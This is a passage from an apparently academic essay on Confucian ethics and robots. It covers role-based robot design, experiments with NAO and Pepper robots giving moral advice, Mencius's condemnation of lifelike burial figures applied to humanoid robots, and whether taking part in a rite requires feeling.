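Later systems weaken the reason for this prediction. Language models can now explain what a nurse owes a patient or a nephew owes an uncle, and apply the explanation to new cases. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through a problem in steps without a separate engine for applying rules. Hybrid systems still exist, since developers often connect models to symbolic tools such as programs that run code, but the models don't seem to need those tools to interpret a social role. The prediction hasn't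 failed, because a machine that can explain a nephew's duties doesn't necessarily observe any duties itself.

### Robots as superiors and as strangers

Confucian roles are often unequal, and Kim and Strudler don't always give the robot the lower role. On their reading, Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi held that authority depends on worth rather than birth. A leader must be competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved. If the robot meets this standard and the human doesn't, the robot should have authority.

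Their example is a robot in an Amazon warehouse that directs workers as they move packages. The robot has an obligation to use its authority properly, and the workers have an obligation to follow its directions. If its authority stops being legitimate, people should be encouraged to object. Where people are in charge, designers should make robots that can object to them.

The warehouse robot's competence is easy to measure, but its commitment to everyone involved is not. A system that maximises packages per hour benefits the company, but it benefits the workers only if its designers have also given weight to their rest and safety. If the pace is injuring people, a worker who complains to the robot is complaining about a target that managers chose. A worthy minister could refuse to enforce such a target. Unless the robot can also refuse, it is only passing on the managers' authority and has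 not earned its own.

Kim and Strudler admit that their model suits families and teams but doesn't work everywhere. They quote the philosopher Jiwei Ci, who complained that Confucians don't know how to relate to people outside family and kinship ties. Kim and Strudler say that people should fall back on individual rights among strangers.

This is a serious limit for robots, many of which work among strangers. Someone who kicks a delivery robot on the pavement isn't on its team. Kim and Strudler don't want robots to have rights, so they can appeal only to the owner's rights. They hope that rites can turn strangers into teammates, as a funeral for a pet implies that the animal had some standing in the household. They leave the question of which rites would work for robots to future research.

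### Robots that rebuke their friends

Kim and Strudler leave the engineering to others. A group of researchers that began at the Colorado School of Mines has worked on a more practical version, in which a robot speaks and acts from an assigned role. In *Confucian Robot Ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) argue that designers already give social robots roles, such as carer or tutor, and should ask what each role requires. They adopt three principles from JeeLoo Liu:

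1. A robot must first of all fulfil its assigned role.
2. It should not act in ways that cause other people the greatest displeasure when it has other options.
3. It must help people to improve morally, unless this conflicts with the first two principles, and must refuse to help with projects that bring out their evil qualities.

Classical Confucianism recognised five main relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Zhu and colleagues suggest that designers need a similar list for robots, perhaps including supervisor and subordinate, owner and owned, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. A robot's role affects what it should say. For example, a Confucian friend has a duty to remonstrate when a friend proposes something wrong, so a robot friend would have to do so too. "Owner and owned" has no counterpart among the classical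 five, and it is hard to see how a robot could be both someone's friend and their property.

*Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* by Wen, Han and Williams combines such roles with general moral norms. This seems sensible, because a role can be corrupt. A loyal assistant to a fraudster needs some standard other than being a good assistant.

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue that a morally competent robot must be willing to deliver a blame-laden rebuke even when this is impolite, and that the ability to do so should be one criterion of artificial moral agency. One reason is that a robot can influence people by failing to object. Elder's *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* describes an experiment in which a robot was told to do something immoral and responded only with a practical question, such as which of two computers it should destroy. People who saw the exchange inferred that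 the robot considered the act permissible, and they judged it more acceptable than they had before.

A robot's rebuke may also damage its rapport with a person if the harshness doesn't match the offence, as Wen and Williams (2022) warn in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*. The *Analects* contains similar advice. Confucius tells Zigong to counsel a friend loyally but to stop if the friend won't listen (12.23), and the disciple Ziyou observes that nagging drives friends away (4.26). A robot friend would therefore need to stop rebuking a person who won't listen.

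### Experiments on role-based advice

If the Confucian approach is right, people might respond better when a robot mentions their role than when it cites a rule. Wen, Jackson and colleagues tested this idea on robots' refusals. A robot instructor asked to help someone cheat could reply "Wouldn't that be cheating?" or "Would a good instructor do that?" According to Zhu and colleagues, preliminary results suggested that the second kind of reply made the robot seem better at its role, but gave no evidence that it made people more reflective.

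In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Boyoung Kim (not Tae Wan Kim), Wen and colleagues then studied moral advice by giving online workers a chance to lie for money. Each worker rolled a virtual die in private and reported the first number. The bonus rose from 10 cents for a one to 90 cents for a five, and a six paid nothing. Before the roll, a small humanoid robot called NAO told some workers by video that cheating was morally wrong, others that cheating would make them a cheater, and others that a good member of their community wouldn't cheat at other workers' expense. A control group got no moral advice.

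About a sixth of honestly reported rolls should be fives. Among the 199 people in the analysis, 18 of 51 in the control group reported a five, as did 20 of 53 who heard the rule, 23 of 48 who heard the warning about becoming a cheater, and 20 of 47 who heard about their role. None of the three groups given advice differed significantly from the control group, and the role-based advice did not prevent cheating.

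In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues ran four online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants had a duller task, counting the words "a", "an" and "the" in a passage from an 1847 book about trades and then in a second passage. Between the passages, NAO either thanked them, told them that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data, or told them that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing good data. The experiments differed in when participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to work.

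The role-based message improved accuracy in only one experiment, in which 105 participants completed the questionnaire after hearing the robot and before starting the second passage. The evidence was fairly strong, as the data were about 18 times more probable if the role-based and control messages differed in effect than if they didn't (a Bayes factor of about 18). In another experiment, with 48 participants, the role-based message improved attitudes toward careful work. None of the experiments found an effect on time spent, intentions or the perceived strength of the norm. The researchers acknowledge that with so many tests, some of the positive findings may be false.

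They suspected that the questionnaire had helped by making people reflect, which would fit the Confucian emphasis on self-examination. Wen, Kim and colleagues tested this more directly with 119 people in a follow-up, *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. Half the participants had to write about what the robot had said and how convincing it was, spending at least three minutes on each question. Their errors fell by an average of 3.6 between the two passages, compared with 0.2 for everyone else. But reflection helped just as much when the robot had appealed to a rule as when it had appealed to a role, so the apparent advantage of role-based language disappeared.

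The follow-up can't show how much the robot's moral language contributed, because everyone in it heard one of the two moral messages. Writing for several minutes about an instruction to be careful might make anyone more careful, whether the instruction came from a robot, a person or a printed sheet.

The best result for role-based advice comes from a laboratory study with a robot in the room. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, had students at George Mason University enter invoice data to earn nine tickets for a prize draw. Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, then described a fundraising event for students in difficulty. It told some participants that morality obliges everyone to help people in need, and others that they belonged to a student community and that a responsible friend would help. Participants decided in private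 how many tickets to donate.

Among 61 participants, the median donation was seven tickets after the role-based advice and four after the rule-based advice. The difference was only just significant (p = .048) on a one-tailed test, which looked only for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have roughly doubled the p-value, putting it above the usual threshold of .05. The study also had no group without advice, so the role may have encouraged generosity or the rule may have discouraged it. There is some sign that the rule discouraged it, since among students who heard the rule, those who felt closest to their fellow students gave the least. Closeness made no difference among those who heard about their role.

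Role-based language has therefore produced one promising result in person and mixed results online. Even a large effect would not show that the robot was a partner in the Confucian sense, because none of these studies compared the robot with a person or a written notice giving the same advice. A poster that reminds drivers they are parents may persuade them to slow down without being a partner in that sense.

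### Shame in front of a robot

Zhu and colleagues hope for a more lasting effect than a few donated tickets. Mencius called the capacity for shame the sprout of righteousness, meaning that the virtue can grow from it with care. According to Elder, the team predicts that a rebuke from a trusted robot could make people blush and, over time, teach them to question their own behaviour when the robot isn't there. She finds this speculative but worth testing. People can become attached to robots; soldiers, for example, have held funerals for machines destroyed on the battlefield.

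However, she also finds evidence that robots can be good teachers because people don't feel ashamed in front of them. Students often take a teacher's criticism of a draft personally and change little, but they rewrite much more when they think the comments come from a machine. Language learners with a robot tutor make more mistakes early on and improve more later, perhaps because they are less afraid of embarrassment. Some older people prefer a robot's help with bathing and using the toilet for a similar reason. It is unclear how a robot's rebukes could cultivate shame if robots help by sparing people from it.

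Elder considers whether shame works differently in moral learning, but rejects this explanation as ad hoc. She also considers whether the students had poor relationships with their teachers. Her own explanation is that a robot works like a cartoon of a person. A smiley face is so simple that people see only a smile, whereas small details can make a nearly realistic face look sinister. Similarly, a robot can play the basic role of a teacher without giving the student any reason to suspect a grudge.

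This fits the Confucian ideal of shame better than it first appears. A mature person measures herself against her own ideals, as if an exemplary person were watching, and isn't ashamed of cheap clothes just because the neighbours can see them. Elder thinks a simplified robot may be closer to this imagined observer than an irritable human teacher. She borrows Puett's idea that ritual creates an "as-if" space, in which people set aside their usual patterns and try others, and suggests that talking with a robot might do something similar.

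The teaching examples offer only indirect support. The evidence about essays comes from a news report and covers how much students rewrote, not whether their writing improved. Elder acknowledges that none of the examples involves moral learning. She proposes experiments that would vary the robot's role, its realism and how long people have known it, to see whether people blush in the moment and change their behaviour afterwards.

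Elder doesn't claim that a robot can fully occupy the role of teacher or friend, and she notes that saying so might conflict with the Confucian demand that people apply the names of roles correctly. Her explanation of why the student accepts the robot's criticism doesn't require the robot to be a real friend, and may even count against making it one. If he accepts the criticism because nobody with feelings or a grudge seems to be behind it, he might find a robot that became a full partner, with its own standing and opinions about him, as hard to listen to as his teacher.

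## The objection to human likenesses put to use

The views so far concern where a robot belongs once somebody has built it, but Confucius once passed judgement on a builder. According to Mencius, he hoped that whoever first made burial figures, the human-shaped figures that mourners put in tombs to serve the dead, would have no descendants. This was a harsh wish, because a man without descendants had nobody to sacrifice to him.

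### What Confucius said about burial figures

Mencius repeats the remark to King Hui of Liang, who has asked him for instruction (1A4). He first gets the king to agree that killing a man with bad government is no different from killing him with a club or a sword, then points out that the king's horses are fat while his people starve. In Eno's (2016) translation of *Mencius*, Confucius cursed the first person to make the figures because they were "made in the image of people and so used". Mencius asks what Confucius would have said about a ruler who let real people starve.

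This argument works as long as the king accepts that making the figures was bad and that starving people is much worse. Mencius doesn't explain what was bad about the figures, and he doesn't need to for this argument.

In the Chinese Text Project's *Tan Gong II*, part of the chapter of funeral stories in the *Record of Rites*, Confucius praises the inventor of spirit articles (*mingqi* 明器), grave goods that look complete but cannot be used. He says that giving the dead the vessels of the living would come dangerously close to burying living people with them. He also approves of straw figures but calls the makers of burial figures inhumane, and a question in the chapter implies that such figures come close to using people. Legge translates the word for a burial figure as "(wooden) automaton".

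Another remark, in *Liji, Tan Gong I (excerpt)*, explains why mourners give the dead objects that can't be used. Treating the dead as entirely dead shows a lack of affection, and treating them as entirely alive shows a lack of wisdom. Spirit articles avoid both mistakes. The mourners give their father a zither out of affection, but leave it untuned because they know he won't play it.

Xunzi describes the same custom in his essay on ritual. The jars are empty, there are mats but no bed, and the mourners bury the carriage but take the horses home. He says spirit articles have the look of real things but not their use, and he thinks this deepens the mourners' grief. He doesn't mention burial figures there, though he condemns killing the living to escort the dead.

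### Likeness, use, or both

Mencius says that the figures look like people and that somebody uses them. The "Tan Gong" verdicts help show how much each feature matters.

| Object in the grave | Does it look human? | Could a living person use it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned zither | No | No | Approved |
| Ordinary household vessel | No | Yes | Close to burying the living |
| Straw figure | Roughly | No | Good |
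| Burial figure | Closely | No | Inhumane |

Confucius approved of the straw figures that mourners used as an escort for the dead, so use alone can't be the problem with burial figures. A rough likeness isn't enough either, since a bundle of straw with arms and legs looks a little like a person. Zhu Xi concluded that the degree of likeness was decisive. Kitamura (1977), in *孟子の作俑について*, a Japanese study of the Mencius passage, quotes his comment that straw figures had only a rough human shape, while burial figures had faces and moving parts and so looked far too much like people.

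A close likeness doesn't seem to be wrong in itself either. Cheng Yi wanted ancestral portraits to be accurate to the last hair, and Zhu Xi did not accuse portrait painters of inhumanity. Unlike burial figures, which show servants, these portraits show ancestors whom the family honours. The most natural reading of Mencius is therefore that the wrong lies in making a close human likeness in order to use it.

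However, "use" may have a narrower meaning here than in English. Early Chinese writers also applied the word to killing a victim as an offering. The *Zuozhuan* records that in 641 BCE the duke of Song had a minor ruler "used" at an altar, and that his minister of war protested that sacrifices exist for the sake of people. If Mencius had this sense in mind, the figure's maker is guilty of a mock human sacrifice, and the figure's job as a cook or groom matters less. A robot that carries plates in a restaurant is used only in the ordinary sense.

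"Tan Gong" also doesn't match Mencius exactly. In it, a household vessel is unsuitable for burial because it works, and a burial figure is unsuitable because it looks human. Both are too much like the things and people around the dead man when he was alive. Kitamura interprets this to mean that a straw figure is so incomplete that it plainly belongs to the world of the dead, while a lifelike figure blurs the boundary between that world and this one. Once that boundary is gone, nothing stops a mourner from replacing the figure with a person.

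Kitamura also warns against treating the two texts as independent sources. He thinks Mencian ideas influenced "Tan Gong" so strongly that using it to explain Mencius is circular.

### Why the combination would be wrong

Many early readers thought the figures would lead to human sacrifice. The *Huainanzi*, a compendium of the second century BCE, compares Confucius, who sighed when people in Lu buried figures with the dead, to a Shang nobleman who sighed when the last Shang king had ivory chopsticks made. According to the *Huainanzi*, both men could tell from the beginning how things would end. Zhao Qi, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary on the *Mencius* in the second century CE, blamed whoever had started making burial figures for the deaths of three of Qin's best men, who were buried with Duke Mu when he died in 621 BCE.

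This reading explains why Confucius was so angry about a doll. It also fits the stories in "Tan Gong" about families who nearly killed people to bury them with their dead. In one that Kitamura retells, Chen Ziju dies, and his wife and steward plan to bury living people with him because he had been ill and would need nursing. His brother objects that this is against the rites, but adds that if the dead man must have nurses, nobody is better suited than his wife and steward, and they drop the plan.

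The widow's mistake began with her belief that the dead need nurses. A carved nurse expresses the same belief, and someone who sincerely holds it may come to think a wooden nurse isn't good enough.

Zhao Qi also remarks that Confucius valued humankind, which suggests that the figures insulted people even if nobody was ever killed. On this reading, carving a figure with a human face and assigning it to permanent service underground is already wrong. The straw figures pose a problem for this reading, because if portraying a person as a servant is insulting, portraying him as a servant made of straw seems at least as bad. A defender could answer that a straw figure hardly portrays a person at all. That may be right, but then the insult depends on the viewer recognising a fellow human being in the figure, and the reading starts to become one about the viewer.

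Eno notes that people usually regard burial figures as a humane replacement for human victims, but that in this passage they are "an initial embodiment of a willingness to sacrifice life to improve one's death". On this reading, the figures matter because of the attitude a person must already have to want them. The explanation could be extended to a worry about habit, since someone who gets used to human forms that exist only to serve him may start to see human beings in the same way.

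The habit reading fits the conversation with King Hui best. The king feeds his horses while people go hungry, because he thinks of his subjects mainly as a resource. Earlier he complained to Mencius that his population wasn't growing, although he worked harder than neighbouring rulers (1A3). He hasn't buried anyone alive, and nobody accuses him of insulting the human form.

The story of the king who spared an ox on its way to slaughter suggests how such a habit might form. Mencius tells him that his pity is enough to make him a true king (1A7), but the pity depends on what he sees. A lifelike figure has a face that would normally prompt some concern, and people have to set that concern aside to shut it in a tomb. This connection between the two passages is an inference. One weakness is that the owners of burial figures generally had real servants and probably learned to see people as usable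 from them. The figures may only have reflected that habit.

### The archaeological order

The slope reading is false as an account of how human sacrifice began in China. A Sixth Tone article about a history of the practice reports sporadic cases in the Yellow River and Yangtze valleys from roughly 6,000 years ago. Smarthistory's *Neolithic China* lists human victims among the offerings in elite Shang tombs. Burial figures generally came much later, with wooden ones in use by the eighth century BCE.

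Burial figures thus existed in China before Duke Mu died, so the dates alone don't rule out Zhao Qi's story about Qin. But Kitamura finds no early record that Qin used such figures before killing the duke's three men, and by then people had been killing retainers for their masters' graves for many centuries. Kitamura concludes that the causal story was an ideology that classical scholars projected back onto history.

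*Reflection of the Things Found in the Tombs*, a student's blog post on work by the archaeologist Armin Selbitschka, reports his point that human sacrifice and burial figures overlapped for nearly a thousand years. That is a long time for one practice to replace the other, so the familiar alternative, that kind-hearted people ended the killing by inventing figures, isn't accurate either. The overlap shows that a family could own figures and still kill people, though not that the figures encouraged sacrifice.

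Part of the slope reading still works as a warning about relapse. Where human sacrifice has stopped but people still remember it, lifelike servants in the grave might keep alive the idea that the dead deserve human service. This warning requires Confucius to have been right about what tempts people, though not about who started the practice, and the evidence about what tempts people is a few stories.

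The wording of "Tan Gong" also allows a claim that doesn't depend on history. In the Chinese, the question is whether the figures aren't "close to" using people, and Zheng Xuan glosses the word as "near". Legge translates this as "danger of its leading to", but it could also mean that making a lifelike servant for the grave already resembles putting a real one there, just as burning a neighbour's effigy resembles attacking him whether or not anyone later does. Zheng Xuan seems to have had a progression in mind, since he says that people who use the vessels of the living *gradually* approach using the living.

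Kitamura suggests another way to defend the word "first" in the curse. The *Gongyang* commentary on the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a chronicle of Lu, often dates the start of a ritual offence to a particular year, then admits that people had committed it earlier. It explains that the *Annals* merely "lodges the beginning" there, to mark where readers should start to condemn the offence. If Confucius's remark works like this, the first maker of burial figures is a moral example, and no excavation could prove Confucius wrong. But the remark then gives no evidence about what burial figures cause.

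Archaeological evidence weakens the habit reading least, because that reading does not depend on whether real servants or wooden ones were buried first. A society that had long buried real servants would quite likely carve wooden ones with the same attitude. Replacing real servants with wooden ones would still have saved lives. The objection in "Tan Gong" is consistent with this, because its preferred alternative, a straw servant, would save just as many.

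### From burial figures to humanoid robots

In *Peculiar Devices*, a magazine history of Chinese automata, Sun (2025) calls *yong* the ancient Chinese term closest to "humanoid robot" because some of the figures had simple moving mechanisms. Sun draws no moral from this historical comparison, so using Confucius's curse as an argument about robots is an inference, as are the three versions of that argument below.

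The broadest version of the objection is that nobody should give a robot a human shape. The classical texts give this little support, because Confucius accepted straw figures and had no recorded objection to likenesses that people honoured. Engineers also have reasons for human proportions unrelated to depicting a servant. Stairs and door handles suit bodies of about our size, and a machine with legs and hands can use them. Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, has a human frame but no human face. For Zhu Xi, faces and moving parts made burial figures objectionable, and Atlas has only the moving parts.

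A better-supported version of the objection applies to close human likenesses used as servants. A dishwasher serves its owner without resembling a servant. Suppose a company sells a domestic robot with a young woman's face, which lowers its eyes when spoken to and apologises when its owner shouts at it. These features do not help it do housework. They are there because some buyers enjoy being waited on by a person, or by something that looks like one. Such a robot is much closer to what Confucius condemned than a factory arm or a faceless walking machine is.

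The third version is advice to designers not to combine a close human likeness with use. Spirit articles keep the look of things but can't be used. A robot has to be useful, so its designers have to give up some of the likeness instead, with visible joints, a plainly mechanical voice and no skin. Elder's advice that chatbots imitating the dead should avoid photorealism also draws on grave goods, but her concern was that mourners should remember that someone had died, whereas the concern here is that owners shouldn't practise giving orders to a human face.

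A story in the *Liezi*, a Daoist collection, shows how a person may hold a human-looking machine to human standards until he sees that it is a machine. In Sun's retelling, the craftsman Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a figure that sings and dances. It winks at the king's concubines, and the furious king orders Yan Shi's execution. Yan Shi takes the figure apart to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and paint, and the king's anger turns to admiration.

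Sun also quotes a rule in the *Record of Rites* that prescribes death for people who confuse the masses with strange skills and devices. Because the rule is directed at confusion, it does not settle the matter against all robots. An openly artificial robot would confuse fewer people than a realistic one.

One test for a particular robot is whether its human likeness contributes to the benefits its makers claim. A robot that enters a damaged nuclear plant may save the life of a worker who would otherwise have gone in. Its makers could fairly say that it replaces a human victim, as people often say burial figures did. But a machine on tracks would save the same life, so the rescue doesn't justify giving the robot a face. A robot that teaches deaf children to lip-read, however, needs a realistic mouth, and it is hard to believe that Confucius's objection applies to that mouth.

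### Serving the dead and serving the living

The biggest difference between the two cases is that burial figures served the dead, while robots serve the living. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Vibrant Role of Mingqi in Early Chinese Burials* describes lively Han and Tang figures, such as drummers kicking up their toes, that were meant to entertain, serve and protect the dead. By then the word *mingqi* covered these figures too, so the distinction Confucius drew in "Tan Gong" had largely disappeared.

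This difference removes most of Kitamura's objection. A kitchen robot can't make people confuse the living with the dead, unless it imitates someone who has died. The difference also weakens the argument that using human likenesses leads to using people. Chen Ziju's widow might have moved from a wooden nurse to a real one because the wooden nurse couldn't nurse anybody. A robot that does the work gives its owner less reason to want a person for it, so if using robots affects the use of people at all, it may make it less likely.

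The habit reading, by contrast, becomes stronger when applied to robots. Mourners saw a burial figure for a few days at most before the tomb was sealed. The owner of a household robot gives it orders every morning in front of his children. If people learn anything about other people from contact with servile human likenesses, they have far more opportunity to learn it from a robot. Whether they do is an empirical question, and neither Confucius nor Mencius offers evidence either way.

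Mencius also treated the objection to burial figures as secondary, using it to shame a king into feeding his subjects. A government that banned humanoid robots but let the workers they had displaced go hungry would follow the letter of Confucius's remark but miss Mencius's reason for repeating it.

### The name "machine-person"

The modern Chinese word for a robot is *jiqiren* 機器人. *Jiqi* means "machine", and its second character is the *qi* 器 of "vessel", while *ren* 人 means "person". Loi (2026) argues in *Are AI Robots Human?* that Chinese speakers don't class robots as a kind of person, even though the word contains *ren*. On Loi's account, the word names something that resembles a human being, without implying that it is one.

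Loi relies on the Confucian doctrine of correct names (*zhengming* 正名). When the disciple Zilu asks Confucius what he would do first if he governed the state of Wei, Confucius says he would correct the names (*Analects* 13.3). He explains that if names are wrong, speech won't fit the facts and undertakings will fail. Rites and music will then decline, punishments won't be fitting, and the people won't know where to put their hands and feet. Elsewhere he tells a duke that good government means the ruler is a ruler and the father is a father (12.11). A name such as "father" therefore both describes a man and sets a standard he may fail to meet.

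Loi thinks Confucius's use of names combined moral guidance with objective fact. The Chinese abstract illustrates this with phrases from *Analects* 17.9, where Confucius recommends the *Book of Poetry* because it can stir people's feelings, help them live together, and teach them the names of many birds, beasts, plants and trees. According to Loi, later Confucians such as Mencius and Xunzi put human concerns at the centre from the start, and modern writers on robots have followed them. These writers usually begin from the distinction between humans and animals, which Mencius based on moral capacities, and ask whether a robot has such capacities. Loi would begin from the wider distinction between humans and things, and find out what kind of thing a robot is and how it develops before judging it.

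Loi is probably right about the word. A snowman in Chinese is a "snow-person" (*xueren* 雪人), but nobody thinks it is a person. The form of the word can't establish this, because a worker is a "work-person" (*gongren* 工人) and is a person. Speakers have to know what snowmen and workers are to tell the difference, which supports Loi's view that naming things correctly involves describing them correctly.

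But correct naming doesn't answer the objection to burial figures, which Mencius explains by saying that they resembled human beings and were put to use. If a robot is a thing that resembles a human being, it has the first feature, and it gains the second when its owner uses it. Confucius condemned the maker of burial figures even though he knew they were made of wood, and he never suggested that anyone had mistaken one for a person.

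## Whether taking part in a rite requires feeling

If a robot is an object in a rite, as a dish or a tablet is, its lack of feeling isn't a fault, just as nobody blamed a burial figure for standing in a tomb without grief. If it is a partner with obligations of its own, as Kim and Strudler propose, people could expect of it what they expect of a mourner or a host. Early Confucians expected feeling from such participants, and faulted a son who stood at his father's grave without grief.

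### Passages that call for feeling

Confucius asks what a man who isn't humane could do with the rites or with music (*Analects* 3.3). In 17.11 he complains that people talk about rites as though they were only jade and silk, and about music as though it were only bells and drums. Jade and silk were gifts for formal visits, so a visitor could bring the right gifts and still be open to this criticism.

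In *Analects* 2.7, the disciple Ziyou asks about filial piety. Confucius answers that people nowadays call a man filial if he keeps his parents fed, but people feed their dogs and horses too. Without reverence, he asks, what is the difference? Reverence must therefore be more than providing food, but it might still be a matter of outward manner, such as how the son puts down the bowl, and a robot could learn that. In 2.8, Confucius even says that the hard part of filial piety is the expression on one's face. But the *Record of Rites* explains that a filial son's pleasant expression comes from deep love, so the expression alone would not have satisfied its compilers.

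The demand for feeling is clearest in a conversation about mourning (Analects 17.21). The disciple Zai Wo wants to cut the mourning period for a parent from three years to one. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade so soon. Zai Wo says he would, and Confucius tells him to go ahead, but calls him inhumane after he leaves. Confucius seems to have seen little use in ordering a man who felt no unease to mourn for the full three years.

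Feeling matters in sacrifice as well. Legge translates *Analects* 3.12 as "He sacrificed to the dead, as if they were present." Seiwert, in *Xunzi*, cites this passage as an early statement of how Confucians understood these rites. In the Sacred-Texts translation of the *Ji Yi*, sacrificing means "directing one's self to" someone, and a son must direct his thoughts to his parents before he can make the offering.

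All these passages concern people who owe something to somebody, such as a son or a host. Confucius never requires sincerity of ritual objects such as silk. The passages therefore count against a robot only if it has a role like the son's, not if it just carries the millet.

### Xunzi's case for form

Xunzi gives outward form more weight. He writes in his chapter on ritual that people naturally want things and fight over them when nobody sets limits, so the early kings created rites to share out goods and limit desires to what those goods could satisfy.

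Xunzi traces sacrifice to longing. A filial son may be enjoying himself with friends when he suddenly remembers the dead and sighs, or feels short of breath. If he could not express this longing, it would stay frustrated, so the ancient kings gave it a form. The host sweeps the temple, sets out low tables and mats, and presents each offering as though someone were going to taste it. The rite also includes his weeping after the guests leave.

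Xunzi says that the gentleman regards sacrifice as part of the human Way, while ordinary people think they are serving ghosts. Seiwert compares this to the modern contrast between secular and religious interpretations of ritual. Xunzi took a similar view of prayers for rain. He thought the rain that follows a prayer would have fallen anyway, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* explains that officials should still pray in a drought because of the effect on people.

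For Xunzi, a sacrifice requires longing for the dead but not belief in spirits, though Wang thinks the rite depends on that belief. A gentleman and a farmer can perform the same sacrifice while disagreeing about ghosts, because both miss their fathers. A robot can certainly perform the sacrifice, but on Xunzi's account performance without longing isn't enough.

Performing a rite also changes what people feel. Xunzi wrote that ritual "cuts off what is too long and extends what is too short", a line that Wong's *Rituals and machines* uses to explain how rites form character. A man who would grieve for his mother for ten years has to stop when the mourning period ends, while one who would be drinking with his friends within a week has to keep mourning long enough to notice what he has lost.

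Xunzi didn't expect people to start with the right feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought any goodness people have is "artifice", meaning traits and habits they acquire through their own conscious actions. A beginner can therefore take part in a rite without feeling much and do nothing wrong. He is still learning, unlike the "village worthy", whom Confucius despised for only appearing good.

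### What a rite could change in a robot

Xunzi never discussed machines, so applying his account to them is an inference. Suppose a temple robot bows at every new moon for ten years and its program stays the same. Its last bow has the same causes as its first, so the rite has taught the robot nothing, though it may have taught the congregation something. A clumsy beginner does better than the robot by Xunzi's standard, because the rite is changing him.

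A robot that runs on a language model is harder to classify. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so a ceremony changes at most the stored notes or conversation history that the model uses later. But they could train a model on accounts of funerals until it reliably lowered its voice and avoided jokes. Xunzi's comparisons make this training look like moral education. He says that crooked wood must be steamed and pressed to become straight, so it would be hard for him to object merely that the shaping came from outside.

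In Xunzi's account, rites trim and stretch desires and griefs that people already have, so he could object that a model has nothing for them to shape. If a model has no grief, training gives it only the conduct of someone grieving. If it has something like grief, or if training produced it, Xunzi's account would apply to the model almost as well as to a person. A system therefore meets even Xunzi's standard only if training changes what it feels as well as how it behaves.

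The drought prayer could also be used to defend robot participants. If officials pray for the sake of the people watching, a robot that reassured them might do just as well. But people in a drought are probably reassured partly because the man praying controls the granary and has shown that he knows they are in trouble. A robot does not control the granary, and its prayer would not show them that an official knew about their trouble.

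### Who has to feel

The claim that a rite requires feeling could mean that a participant must feel something during the rite, or only that the participant must be able to learn to feel it. A weaker requirement is that other people must be able to respond appropriately to the participant, whatever it feels. The early texts don't separate these requirements, but they give evidence about which of them applies to each role in a sacrifice.

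| Place in the sacrifice | Must it feel? | Must it be able to learn to feel? | Must others be able to respond fittingly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel | No | No | Yes, by handling it with reverence |
| Spirit tablet | No | No | Yes, by honouring the ancestor through it |
| Personator | No | Probably not | Yes, by treating him as the ancestor |
| Officiant, such as the invocator | Yes, though a beginner may be excused | Yes | Yes, by letting him speak for the family |
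| Host | Yes, though a beginner may be excused | Yes | Yes, by joining in his offering |

In the *Record of Rites*, Confucius tells Master Zeng that the personator should be a grandson of the dead man, and that someone should carry the boy if he is very young. A baby feels no reverence for a grandfather he may never have met. He will probably learn to, but Confucius's condition is that he be a grandson, not that he be able to learn. The baby can take the seat because his father can bow to him there. A robot's lack of feeling therefore wouldn't disqualify it as a personator, though it might be ineligible because it has no ancestors.

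The demands on an officiant are stricter, since Confucius couldn't bear to watch people perform rites without reverence (3.26). An invocator at his first sacrifice may be too nervous to think about anything except his lines, and the family will forgive him because he will improve. If a robot can never come to mean the words it recites, it can't hold the invocator's office in the full sense. The family could still use it as a vessel to announce the host's words, as they might use a bell to announce the start of the rite.

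This sets a difficult standard for the partner view. A robot with obligations in a rite has a role like the officiant's or the host's, the two roles in which feeling matters most. Kim and Strudler's functionalism would accept as a participant a robot whose states functioned as a mourner's do, but not one that only moved like a mourner.

### Inner life and its effect on other people

Whether people can respond fittingly to a robot may depend on what they think is going on inside it. In *How could you even ask that?*, Elder (2020) argues that robot ethicists have wrongly separated two questions. Some ask whether a robot has an inner life, such as consciousness, while others ask how it affects the people around it.

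Elder thinks the first group overlooks how much people care about things with no inner life, such as works of art, religious objects and corpses. She thinks the second overlooks that a good relationship involves opening oneself to another point of view, which is difficult if the other party doesn't have one. People also care whether someone's appearance matches his inner state. Aristotle thought that a person deceived by a false friend has more right to complain than the victim of a counterfeiter, and Confucius valued *xin* 信, which Elder explains as making one's deeds match one's words.

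The two questions are hard to separate. For example, a widow takes comfort from a colleague's letter of condolence, then learns that his office software wrote and sent it without his knowledge. The words are the same, but she loses most of the comfort because it depended on her belief that he was sorry.

Feelings can also be fitting when the thing that prompts them feels nothing. Elder points out that Confucius valued music for the feelings it arouses, and nobody thinks a song has to feel happiness to arouse it. She also discusses funerals, drawing on Amy Olberding's work on Xunzi. A corpse looks like the person the family loved, but it is also starting to disgust them. Adorning it keeps the disgust from spoiling their affection. The mourners know the corpse feels nothing, but their tenderness toward it isn't a mistake.

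Elder extends this reasoning to the funerals soldiers have held for their robots. The ceremony makes no difference to the robot, but it lets the soldiers acknowledge what the machine did for them and express their attachment within limits. She adds that such practices work badly if people think of the robot as mere practice equipment, because nobody learns consideration from something they regard only as a means to learning it.

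Her argument works well for a robot that people mourn, but less well for one that claims to mourn. A machine that plays the music at a funeral has the same role as the song, and people can be moved by it without believing anything false. A machine that tells the widow it is sorry for her loss invites her to believe that it feels sorrow. If it doesn't, she has Aristotle's complaint, though against the designer rather than the machine. Applying *xin* here would mean that a robot in a rite shouldn't express feelings without good reason to think it has them.

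### Sending something else

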